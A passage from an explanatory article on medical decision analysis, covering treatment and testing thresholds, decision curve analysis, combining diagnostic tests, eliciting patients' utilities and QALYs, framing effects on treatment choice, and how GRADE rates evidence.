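Many treatments also fail in some of the patients who need them. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the model to include this. If the treatment for caseopathy worked only half the time, and everyone who took it still had the side effects, $B$ would fall to 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the threshold would double to 17 percent. The same calculation shows that if one patient in five has caseopathy, the treatment is worthwhile only if it works at least 42 percent of the time.

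### When to test first

So far the doctor has had to choose whether to treat without being able to learn more, but usually a test is available. Pauker and Kassirer added testing as an option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), replacing their single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the *testing threshold*, and should treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

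These thresholds depend on how good the test is. Its *sensitivity* is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 minus the specificity. The test may also do harm, through pain, complications or delay. This harm, $r$, is measured on the same scale as $B$ and $H$ and applies to everyone who has the test.

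The derivation compares three strategies. Count the utility of treating nobody as zero. Then

$$\text{treat everybody} = pB - (1-p)H$$
$$\text{test, and treat if positive} = p \cdot \text{sens} \cdot B - (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR} \cdot H - r$$

In the second line, only the patients with the disease whom the test detects get the benefit, and only the healthy patients with false alarms suffer the harm of treatment. The testing threshold is the probability at which testing is exactly as good as treating nobody. Setting the second line to zero and solving for $p$ gives

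$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{\text{FPR}\cdot H + r}{\text{FPR}\cdot H + \text{sens}\cdot B}$$

The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing is exactly as good as treating everybody. Setting the two lines equal gives

$$p_{\text{test-treat}} = \frac{\text{spec}\cdot H - r}{\text{spec}\cdot H + \text{FNR}\cdot B}$$

This example uses the treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm ($B$ = 9, $H$ = 1) and a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The test does one-fiftieth as much harm as an unneeded treatment ($r$ = 0.02).

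- Testing threshold: (0.1 × 1 + 0.02) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9) = 0.12/8.2, or about 1.5 percent
- Test-treatment threshold: (0.9 × 1 − 0.02) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.88/1.8, or about 49 percent

The doctor should therefore test patients whose probability of disease is between 1.5 and 49 percent. The next table gives the total utility of each strategy for 1,000 patients, compared with treating nobody.

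| Patients with the disease | Treat nobody | Test, treat positives | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 0 | −38 | −900 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| 600 in 1,000 | 0 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

In the first row, the test finds nine of the ten people with the disease, a gain of 81, but it leads to 99 needless treatments and exposes 1,000 people to the test. In the last row, testing spares 360 healthy people treatment, but it leaves 60 people with the disease untreated, and each of them loses nine times as much as a healthy person gains.

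### A result has to be able to change the treatment

The thresholds are easiest to explain when the test is harmless ($r$ = 0), which puts them at 1.2 and 50 percent. Of 100 patients with a 50 percent chance of disease, 50 test negative, of whom 45 are healthy and 5 have the disease. A patient who tests negative therefore still has a 10 percent chance of disease, which is the treatment threshold. If the chance before the test was above 50 percent, the doctor should treat even after a negative result, so the test is pointless. Similarly, a patient who starts at 1.2 percent and tests positive ends up at 10 percent. If the chance before the test was below 1.2 percent, the doctor should not treat even after a positive result.

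*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* applies this rule to the exercise test, in which a patient exercises while a machine records the heart's electrical activity. The test detects about 70 percent of people with coronary artery disease and is falsely positive in about 15 percent of people without it. Among men whose chest pain is typical of the disease, about 90 percent have it. A positive result raises that figure to 98 percent and a negative one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would start medication at a probability well below 76 percent, so neither result would change their decision. For a man with a 30 percent chance of the disease, the test moves the probability to 67 or 13 percent, which could easily change the decision.

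A test is worthwhile only if its result could change the treatment, but that alone is not enough. In the worked example, a patient with a 1.3 percent chance of disease should be treated after a positive result, but such results are too rare to justify the small harm of testing. De Rooij and colleagues point out that this matters most for invasive tests and where tests are scarce. If the harm of the test in the example rose from 0.02 to 0.5, testing would be worthwhile only when the chance of disease was between 7 and 22 percent. If the harm rose above 0.72, testing would never be worthwhile.

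The model also corrects a natural intuition about when to test. A doctor who thinks a patient is as likely to have the disease as not could hardly be less certain of the diagnosis. But in the example, that doctor should skip the test and treat. The test is most valuable at a probability of 10 percent, where the doctor is fairly confident that the patient is healthy but has no idea whether to treat. (A test can have other uses, such as reassuring the patient or showing how the disease will progress. The model gives these no weight unless the analyst adds them.)

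Rules about testing can rest on an unstated value judgment. In 2013 a task force of the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease if its probability was below 15 percent, and to diagnose it without further tests if the probability was above 85 percent. The noninvasive tests are wrong about 15 percent of the time, so the task force reasoned that testing in either case would produce more wrong diagnoses than not testing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) objects that this ignores the harm and cost of the tests and assumes that $B$ equals $H$. Counting wrong diagnoses is reasonable only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas support the objection, since they give thresholds of exactly 15 and 85 percent when $B$ = $H$, sensitivity and specificity are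 both 0.85, and the test is harmless. If treatment did nine times as much good as harm, the thresholds would be 2 and 39 percent.

### When the disease is the thing to prevent

The model assumes that the patient has or lacks the disease at the time of the decision, and that the utilities don't depend on how likely the disease is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) argue in *The threshold model revisited* that analysts often break this assumption by defining the disease as the future event that the treatment is meant to prevent, which makes them count the event twice.

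Their example is the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots. People who have had a clot in a deep vein or a lung take an anticoagulant for some months and then must decide whether to continue. In a trial of such patients, another clot formed in 42 of the 594 who took a placebo (7.1 percent) and in 8 of the 602 who took rivaroxaban (1.3 percent). The drug therefore cut the risk of another clot by 81 percent, but it added a 4.8 percent risk of bleeding. Suppose for simplicity that a bleed is as bad as a clot.

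An analyst can reach the wrong decision by counting the probability of disease twice. Suppose the analyst calculates the benefit as the 81 percent reduction times the 7.1 percent risk of a clot, or 0.058 clots prevented per patient. This figure doesn't yet subtract the harm from bleeding, so the threshold is harm divided by benefit, 0.048/0.058, or 83 percent. If "disease" means another clot, the analyst then compares this threshold with the patient's 7.1 percent risk, which is already included in the benefit, and advises stopping the drug. But in 100 patients the drug prevents about 5.8 clots and causes 4.8 bleeds, so continuing is slightly better.

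To repair this, Djulbegovic and colleagues define the disease as the tendency to form clots, which a patient who has already had one certainly has. The probability of disease is then 1, and the doctor asks instead how high the risk of another clot must be to justify the drug:

$$M_t = \frac{\text{harm of treatment}}{\text{relative risk reduction}} = \frac{0.048}{0.812} = 5.9\%$$

The average patient in the trial, at 7.1 percent, is above this threshold. The threshold falls to 4.4 percent for a patient who considers a bleed three quarters as bad as a clot.

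The 1975 formula gives the same answer if the analyst uses the right inputs. For a patient who would otherwise have another clot, the drug prevents 0.812 clots and causes 0.048 bleeds on average, so $B$ is 0.764 and $H/(H+B)$ is again 5.9 percent. The criticism is therefore about how people have applied the formula, as Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge. They also think this misapplication explains part of the gap between the model and what doctors do, which other researchers have attributed to regret or intuition.

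Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, reach the same rule with simpler arithmetic. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of patients, its benefit equals its harm when the risk of a heart attack is 10 percent, because the drug lowers that risk by 1 percentage point. The threshold for treatment is therefore 10 percent. It would be 5 percent if the drug were twice as effective.

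### Net benefit and prediction models

To use such a threshold, a doctor must estimate the patient's risk, often with a prediction model, a statistical formula that turns facts about a patient into a probability. Researchers commonly report how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it, but this doesn't show whether using the model would benefit patients. Vickers and his colleague Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to answer that question. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, a search of the medical literature for the method finds more than 3,400 results from 2022 alone.

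The method uses the treatment threshold in reverse. Someone who knows $B$ and $H$ can calculate the threshold, and someone who knows the threshold can calculate the ratio of $B$ to $H$. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer but not at a lower one, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains. At a threshold of 10 percent, the ratio is nine to one. So if $p_t$ is the threshold, one false positive cancels out $p_t/(1-p_t)$ of a true positive, and among $n$ patients

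$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

This is the expected utility of testing in Pauker and Kassirer's model, excluding the test's harm and divided by $B$. Böttcher and Felder trace the idea to 1884, when C. Peirce used the same trade-off to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Ten percent of the men have a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test has a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so out of 100 men, it is positive in 4 of the 10 who have a high-grade cancer and 9 of the 90 who don't. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.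 The net benefit is therefore 4 − 1 = 3 per 100 men, equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy finds all 10 cancers but involves 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 10 − 10 = 0.

Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold for biopsy | Biopsy nobody | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
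| 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.8 | −12.5 |

*(Net benefit per 100 men)*

A decision curve is a graph of these numbers over the range of reasonable thresholds. The test is the best of the three strategies for any threshold between about 7 and 31 percent. These limits are the risks of high-grade cancer after each result, which are 6 in 87 for men who test negative and 4 in 13 for men who test positive. A man with a threshold of 5 percent would want a biopsy whatever the result, so he has no use for the test. A decision curve shows how a given group of patients would have to value the outcomes for the test to be worthwhile, whereas Pauker and Kassirer took the benefit and harm as given and worked out which patients to test.

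For a prediction model, "positive" means that the predicted risk is at or above the threshold, so the numbers of true and false positives change with the threshold. In the hypothetical study, the prediction model is better than the test. It is also better than giving every man a biopsy, unless the threshold is below 2 or 3 percent. Vickers and colleagues also show how a model can rank patients well and still harm them. If someone divided all the model's predictions by ten, the men's ranking would stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk would be told his risk was 4 percent and would probably decline the biopsy. Net benefit would reflect this mistake, but a measure of ranking would not.

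If the test itself does harm, the analyst can subtract that harm from the test's net benefit. To estimate it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. Böttcher and Felder cite a urologist who would do at most ten ultrasound examinations through the rectum to find one cancer. The harm of each examination is then a tenth of the benefit of finding one cancer, which amounts to 10 true positives per 100 men tested. If the test in the example were that harmful, its net benefit at a 10 percent threshold would fall from 3 to −7.

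Decision curves are harder to use when doctors disagree about the threshold or when there are more than two possible diagnoses. If one model is better for cautious doctors and another for bold ones, their curves cross. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, deal with both problems by averaging the results into a single score. They weight each threshold by how commonly doctors hold it, and each distinction between diagnoses by its clinical importance. They applied this to models that predict the severity of dehydration in patients with diarrhea, and found that two newer models identified patients who would benefit from treatment better than the World Health Organization's criteria did. The score is convenient for choosing one model for a whole hospital, but it can hide the fact that a doctor with a particular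 threshold would do better with another model.

### More than one test

Doctors often have several tests for the same disease and must decide which to use, in what order, and how to combine the results. Böttcher and Felder extend the 1980 model to these choices. With two tests, the doctor can require both to be positive before treating (the "and" rule) or treat if either is positive (the "or" rule). If the tests make their mistakes independently, the "and" rule's sensitivity is the product of the two tests' sensitivities, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. It gives fewer false alarms but misses more disease, and the "or" rule does the opposite.

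One of their examples uses two blood tests for prostate cancer, where the "treatment" is a biopsy. The first measures how much of a man's PSA is not bound to other proteins, and the second measures a related protein, hK2.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Free PSA | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| hK2 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Both positive | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Either positive | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Suppose that the threshold for a biopsy is 26 percent and that the harm of each blood test is a hundredth of the benefit of a biopsy to a man with cancer. Böttcher and Felder find that the best strategy then depends on how likely cancer is. Between 12 and 27 percent, the doctor should do a biopsy only if both blood tests are positive. Between 27 and 44 percent, it is best to use free PSA alone, and between 44 and 63 percent, a positive result on either test is enough. Above 63 percent, the doctor should do the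 biopsy without testing first. It makes sense to demand less evidence as cancer becomes more likely, because the main danger shifts from false alarms to missed cancers.

The order of the tests doesn't affect the accuracy of the combination, but it does affect how many tests patients have. Under the "and" rule, a patient needs the second test only if the first is positive, so the doctor should start with hK2, which is positive less often. Under the "or" rule, the second test is needed only if the first is negative, so free PSA should come first. A test's being cheap or harmless is also a reason to do it first, because everyone has the first test and only some have the second.

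Cost can even make a less accurate strategy the better one. In Böttcher and Felder's example of bowel cancer, which counts money as well as health, a test for blood in the stool costs $19 and a stool DNA test costs $649. Combinations of the two tests are more accurate than the stool blood test alone. But for a person with a 2 percent chance of cancer, the stool blood test alone is best if the benefit of treating someone who has cancer is more than 20 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the ratio is between 2.3 and 20, the doctor should treat only if both tests are positive.

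Böttcher and Felder also compare their prostate thresholds with official German figures, which put a man's chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years at 2.5 percent at age 55 and 6.7 percent at age 75. Both are below the 12 percent at which testing becomes worthwhile. Böttcher and Felder conclude that these tests would make sense only for men over 65, and only if a biopsy did more than ten times as much good in a man with cancer as harm in a man without. This conclusion is less certain than the mathematics behind it. The chance of developing cancer over ten years isn't the chance of having it today, which is the probability the model uses. The accuracy figures come from men who already had a raised PSA, and Böttcher and Felder warn that the tests may be less accurate in men at lower risk. They also assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same men tend to get false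 positives on both, a second positive result is weaker evidence than the calculation implies, and requiring two positives prevents fewer unnecessary biopsies.

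## How are good and bad outcomes given a value?

Every threshold depends on a benefit and a harm, and each of those is a difference between two utilities. The only way to find out how bad incontinence would be for a man is to ask him, because it can't be measured in a laboratory as his PSA can. Researchers have several ways of asking, and the same person may give a different answer to each.

### Three ways to ask

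In the opening example, the patient valued life on the drug at 0.85. An interviewer gets such a figure by describing the state of health to the patient, including its effects on mood, work and family, and then using one of three common methods.

In the *standard gamble*, the patient imagines a choice between living on the drug for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. The interviewer varies the odds. The patient takes the gamble when the chance of full health is 95 percent and refuses it at 75 percent. At 85 percent the patient has no preference, so the utility of life on the drug is 0.85.

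In the *time trade-off*, the patient compares ten years on the drug with a shorter life in full health, and neither option involves risk. The interviewer shortens the healthy life until the two seem equally good. If that happens at eight years, the utility of life on the drug is 8/10 = 0.80.

With a *rating scale*, the patient marks a point on a line from 0 (death) to 100 (full health). A mark at 70 gives a utility of 0.70. This is the quickest method, but the patient doesn't have to accept any risk or give up years of life, so it is hard to know what the 70 means.

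Only the standard gamble gives a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because only it involves risk. The choice of method can also change the choice of treatment. If 82 percent of patients survived the operation, the figure of 0.85 would favor the drug, while the other two figures would favor the operation.

These three answers are invented, but gaps of this size occur. For *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (1994), Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues interviewed 30 Dutch men who had recovered from testicular cancer. The men valued two kinds of life after surgery, one with regular check-ups only and one that began with six months of chemotherapy. Each lasted either two or ten years and ended in death.

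| | Time trade-off | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ups, 2 years | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy first, 2 years | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Check-ups, 10 years | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chemotherapy first, 10 years | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The correction deals with a known flaw in the time trade-off. Dividing eight years by ten assumes that every year of life is worth the same. Someone who cares more about the next few years than about distant ones gives up the last two years of ten quite readily, so the division makes the illness look worse than it is to that person. If $x$ healthy years are as good as $y$ years of illness, the corrected utility is

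$$u = \left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^r$$

where $r$ is 1 for a person who values all years equally and less than 1 for a person who values early years more. Stiggelbout and colleagues estimated $r$ from separate questions about length of life, and the men's average was 0.74. For the patient in the example, 0.80 to the power of 0.74 is 0.85, the same as the standard gamble.

In the study, the correction closed between two fifths and three quarters of the gap. The rest may arise because people tend to overestimate small probabilities. A 10 percent risk of death seems larger to them than it is, so they demand better odds before accepting the gamble, which raises the standard gamble's figure.

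The interviews also showed how hard the questions are. One man could not answer any of the time trade-off questions, and four could not answer those about length of life. Three others had clearly misunderstood the time trade-off, and Stiggelbout and colleagues discarded eight of their scores. Most of the interviewees were young men in good health, and the questions alone took them 25 to 75 minutes, so a frightened patient in a short appointment would probably do worse.

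### Adding up the years

Treatments often change both how long patients live and how well. Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, combine the two by multiplying the years a patient lives by the utility of the patient's health during those years. Suppose that after an operation a patient would spend half a year recovering, at a utility of 0.5, and then live seven and a half years at 0.9. With a drug, the patient would live nine years at 0.7.

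- Operation: 0.5 × 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.9 = 7.0 QALYs
- Drug: 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 QALYs

The drug gives a longer life, but the operation gives more QALYs. If the operation also killed 5 percent of patients, its expected total would be 0.95 × 7.0 = 6.65 QALYs, still more than the drug's. The two would tie if the operation killed 10 percent.

The totals are only as good as the utilities. If another method put life on the drug at 0.80, the drug would give 7.2 QALYs and be the better choice. QALYs also count a year as the same whether it comes now or in a decade, and most of the Dutch men did not see their lives that way. (Health economists use QALYs mainly to compare treatments' costs with their effects, which is a different task from choosing for one patient.)

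### Surgery or radiotherapy for lung cancer

In the 1970s, patients with lung cancer were more likely to be alive after five years if they had surgery rather than radiotherapy, but some died from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data for the two treatments, they found that radiotherapy was the better choice for several of the patients.

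The method resembles the standard gamble, but it varies the length of life instead of the odds. The patient chooses between a guaranteed number of healthy years and a gamble with equal chances of ten healthy years and immediate death. Suppose the patient finds the two options equally good when the guarantee is one year. If ten years has a utility of 1 and immediate death a utility of 0, one year has a utility of 0.5. Similar questions give the rest of the curve relating length of life to utility.

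The next table applies such a curve to survival figures that McNeil used in a later experiment. For simplicity, patients who die in the first year are counted as living for six months, those who die between the first and fifth years for three years, and the rest for ten years.

| Patient dies | Surgery (per 100) | Radiotherapy (per 100) | Utility if all years count equally | Utility to the cautious patient |
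|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later in the first year | 22 | 23 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Between one and five years | 34 | 55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 1 | 1 |

If all years count equally, surgery has an expected utility of 0.45 and radiotherapy 0.40. For the cautious patient, surgery has 0.67 and radiotherapy 0.70, so that patient should choose radiotherapy, even though the chance of living five years is 22 percent with radiotherapy and 34 percent with surgery. A patient should avoid surgery if they would accept less than about 2.4 years for certain in place of the even chance of ten years. When Stiggelbout and colleagues later asked men how many certain years they would accept, the answers ranged from one to seven.

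Such patients may be afraid of gambling, or they may care most about the next year or two, perhaps because of a child's wedding or unfinished work. The calculation is the same in either case.

Surgery has since become much safer. In a study of about 85,000 patients with early lung cancer, described in Pharmacy Times' *Surgery vs Radiation*, 2.1 percent died within 30 days of surgery and 0.7 percent within 30 days of focused radiation. If surgery in the table killed 2 patients in 100 instead of 10, and the eight additional survivors fared like the others, its expected utility for the cautious patient would rise to 0.73, and that patient should choose it too. The trade-off remains, however. Among American patients over 80 in *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* (2025), those who had surgery did worse than those who had radiation for the first seven months and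 better afterward. Median survival was 67 months with surgery and 33 with radiation. Some of the later advantage may be because surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients.

People weigh the quality of life as well as its length. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied cancer of the larynx, where surgery offers better survival but radiotherapy preserves normal or nearly normal speech. They interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, all healthy, and calculated that about one in five would choose radiotherapy to keep their voice.

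### Ninety survive or ten die

A harder problem is that people's choices can depend on how the same outcomes are described. In a later experiment, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Others read the same facts stated as deaths, with 10 people dying during treatment, 32 dead by one year and 66 by five. Among those who read about survival, 75 percent chose surgery, compared with 58 percent of those who read about deaths.

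All three groups shifted in the same direction. Medical training did little to prevent the shift. *Puzzle*, a teaching page on Statistics.com, gives the doctors' figures as 84 percent and 50 percent. More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments and when they gave average life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving.

The usual interpretation is that the difference between no deaths and ten feels larger than the difference between 100 survivors and 90. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) suspected a simpler explanation, that readers don't realize the death figures are running totals. The 32 deaths by one year include the ten during treatment, and readers who miss this will add 10, 32 and 66 and get 108 deaths among 100 patients.

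Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a far larger effect than in 1982, with 81 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 20 percent in the death version. Several students said the numbers did not add up. The researchers then tested a clearer wording on another group: 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five. In this group, 73 percent chose surgery in the survival version and 71 percent in the death version. In a third study, all 430 participants read about deaths. Surgery was chosen by 17 percent of those given the original wording and 69 percent of those given the clearer one.

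So at least in Milan, most of the shift came from misreading the numbers, not from unstable values. This is encouraging, because better wording can fix a misreading. But misreading may not explain all of the 1982 result, since the Italian text seems to have confused people more than the original did. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments, also found that wording affects choices, with people about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival as when they read about deaths.

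It is less clear whether this happens in real consultations. Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant association between how the physician described the outcomes and which treatment was chosen. But the physicians tended to describe outcomes similarly, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect.

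The standard gamble is open to the same problem, because an interviewer can describe its odds as an 85 percent chance of full health or a 15 percent chance of death. Answers also depend on the patient's starting point. In *Risk Attitudes in Health* (Breyer and Fuchs, 1982), about two thirds of 325 clinic patients preferred certain relief from headaches to a gamble with the same average relief, but about two thirds preferred the gamble when the headaches were a side effect. An interviewer should therefore give the odds both ways and check that the patient has understood them. If the patient's answer still changes with the wording, the patient has no settled view yet.

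### Whose values?

Doctors are a poor substitute for their patients in judging how much an outcome is worth. *Trading treatment toxicity for survival in locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer* compared the views of cancer patients and staff on adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy. If the more toxic combination raised the chance of surviving three years by 10 percentage points, 60 percent of the patients but only 15 percent of the staff would consider it. Staff who relied on their own values would have withheld the combination from many patients willing to consider it.

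The average patient isn't a good substitute either, because patients differ greatly. Brundage, Davidson and colleagues also found large differences between patients in *Using a treatment-tradeoff method to elicit preferences*, but each patient's answers were consistent. Their method stays close to the real decision. The interviewer describes two treatments and raises the survival advantage of the more toxic one until the patient would switch to it. This doesn't produce a general-purpose utility, but patients don't have to imagine gambles that risk instant death.

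Healthy members of the public are a third possible source of values. Their values make some sense for deciding what a health service should fund, since they pay for it and any of them may fall ill. But they rate illnesses differently than patients do, and Stiggelbout and colleagues conclude that for medical decisions, researchers should interview patients.

Even then, it matters which patients are asked. Someone choosing a treatment today has to imagine the side effects, while someone who has lived with them for a year knows what they are like but may have adapted to them. Among the Dutch men, those who had undergone chemotherapy seemed more cautious about length of life than those who had not, with an average $r$ of 0.68 against 0.92, although with 26 men the difference could be due to chance. If experience does change people's values, a patient may value an outcome differently when choosing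 a treatment than when living with the result, and no method of measurement can show which value is right. The doctor can at least tell a patient who is choosing what people who have had the treatment report.

### Are the numbers worth having?

One response is to discard these numbers. If the same two years of life are worth 0.64 by one method and 0.81 by another, a calculation based on either looks more exact than it is. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, raise several further objections, directed at McNeil's 1978 study. Fear and denial soon after a diagnosis could distort a patient's answers, and the patient might forget to consider their family. A patient with a religious rule against suicide might refuse any gamble with an even chance of immediate death, and so appear more cautious than they are. The questions concern only the amount of life left,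 so a patient who thought a quick death in surgery more dignified than a slow one could not easily say so.

A doctor who refuses to measure values still acts on some. Pauker and McNeil (1981) point out that the traditional measures of success, five-year survival and life expectancy, ignore patients' preferences, but choosing by either measure still implies a set of values. Choosing by five-year survival gives a utility of 1 to every patient alive at five years and 0 to everyone else, which makes dying on the operating table no worse than dying after four good years, a view hardly anyone holds. Choosing by life expectancy gives every year the same value, whether the patient is sick or well. And a doctor who recommends the operation by instinct in the QALY example has assumed that life on the drug is worth less than 0.78, the value at which the two treatments tie.

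This reply shows that doctors can't avoid valuing outcomes, but not that a measured utility is closer to what the patient wants than a good doctor's impression after a long talk. Bursztajn and Hamm wanted researchers to test whether it is by including the doctor's intuitive approach in comparisons of methods. They concluded that utility measurements are useful alongside conversation but can't replace it.

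Sensitivity analysis can show whether disagreement between the three methods matters. In the QALY example, the decision depends only on whether life on the drug is worth more or less than 0.78. If the methods give 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for a patient, all three values are below 0.78, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they give 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, the values fall on both sides of 0.78. The decision is then close, and the doctor should tell the patient so instead of picking one figure. The values are useful as long as the doctor treats them as a range.

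### Putting one patient's values into a model

Some researchers have built individual patients' preferences into their models. In *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025) found 45 such applications, most often for cancer and diseases of the heart and blood vessels. One, by Lazaridis and Mansour, uses expected utility to help decide whether, after a severe stroke, surgeons should remove part of the skull to relieve pressure on the brain. The operation can save the patient's life but may leave them disabled, so the model ranks the possible outcomes by the patient's view of how much disability is acceptable.

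Other applications use multi-criteria decision analysis. In its simplest form, this method scores each treatment on several features, multiplies each score by how important that feature is to the patient, and adds up the results. A tool by Kremer and colleagues does this for multiple sclerosis drugs, with features such as effectiveness, safety and ease of use. The arithmetic is similar to that of expected utility, but the weights are measures of importance instead of probabilities.

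In 14 of the 45 applications, the developers listed what matters to patients, using sources such as earlier research or expert panels, and individual patients then gave each item a weight. Other developers questioned each patient from the start. Five applications used the standard gamble and one used the time trade-off. Fusiak and colleagues report that including preferences can substantially change the recommended treatment, as McNeil's lung cancer study would suggest.

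People seem willing to answer such questions. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025), 123 people in Germany, most with university degrees, tried five methods on an imaginary progressive disease, and 82 percent could imagine using at least one for a real decision. Their favorite was a series of choices between pairs of treatments that differed in two features. Its average satisfaction was 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the standard gamble and 3.0 for the time trade-off. But this method gives weights for the features of treatments, not utilities on a scale from death to full health, so a doctor could not put its results directly into the threshold formulas.

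Doctors' willingness to use the tools is largely unknown. More than half of the 45 publications did not examine whether patients or clinicians would accept the tool. Patients accepted most of the tools they tried. Clinicians tried only one and judged it negatively.

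## What should a doctor do when the evidence is weak?

Suppose an old treatment cures 60 percent of patients. A new one has the same side effects, but researchers have tested it only in a few small, poorly run studies, which leave doctors unsure whether it cures 50 percent of patients or 80 percent. A patient needs one of the two treatments now.

Decision analysis compares the expected results, however poor the evidence. If $q$ is the chance that the new treatment cures 80 percent, its expected cure rate, in percent, is

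$$80q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 30q$$

This is more than 60 if $q$ is above one third. A doctor who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should prescribe the new treatment, because its expected cure rate is 65 percent. Better studies might change $q$, but the patient can't wait for them.

Evidence-based medicine is more cautious than simply choosing the treatment with the best expected outcome. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its principle is that how far an action is justified depends on how trustworthy the evidence for it is. By that standard, a few poor studies don't justify telling doctors everywhere to switch to a new treatment, even if its expected outcome looks better.

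### How GRADE rates evidence and advice

Most writers of clinical guidelines who apply this principle use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Researchers began work on it in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organizations have endorsed it or use it.

Users of GRADE first rate the evidence on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Certainty currently means how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range, so the rating depends on which threshold or range is chosen. In the example, users might have high certainty that the new treatment cures at least 40 percent of patients but low certainty that it cures more patients than the old one.

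Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, part of a recent series on the essentials of the system. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Five problems can lower the rating:

- *Risk of bias*: the studies have flaws, such as many patients dropping out.
- *Inconsistency*: the studies disagree with one another.
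- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question.
- *Imprecision*: the studies are too small to pin down the effect.
- *Publication bias*: researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* also lists three reasons to raise the certainty rating: the effect is large, it grows with the dose, or the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The overall rating is the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. So even with excellent trials of a drug's benefit, the overall rating can be low if a critical harm, such as bleeding from anticoagulants, is poorly understood.

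The panel writing the guideline then recommends for or against the treatment, either strongly or conditionally. A strong recommendation means practically all patients should have the treatment. A conditional (or weak) one means they probably should, but it may not suit everyone. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. They should also consider the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values and, especially for whole populations, cost and fairness.

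GRADE and decision analysis therefore conflict less than they seem to. A panel could conditionally recommend the new treatment in the example, and a doctor who followed that advice would usually make the same choice as one who used decision analysis. The conflict arises when people treat weak evidence as a reason to recommend nothing. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that official bodies are often reluctant to recommend treatments without reliable evidence of benefit, and that evidence-based medicine may therefore lead mainly to underuse. They report that only about a fifth of recommendations rest on consistent, high-quality evidence, so the problem comes up often.

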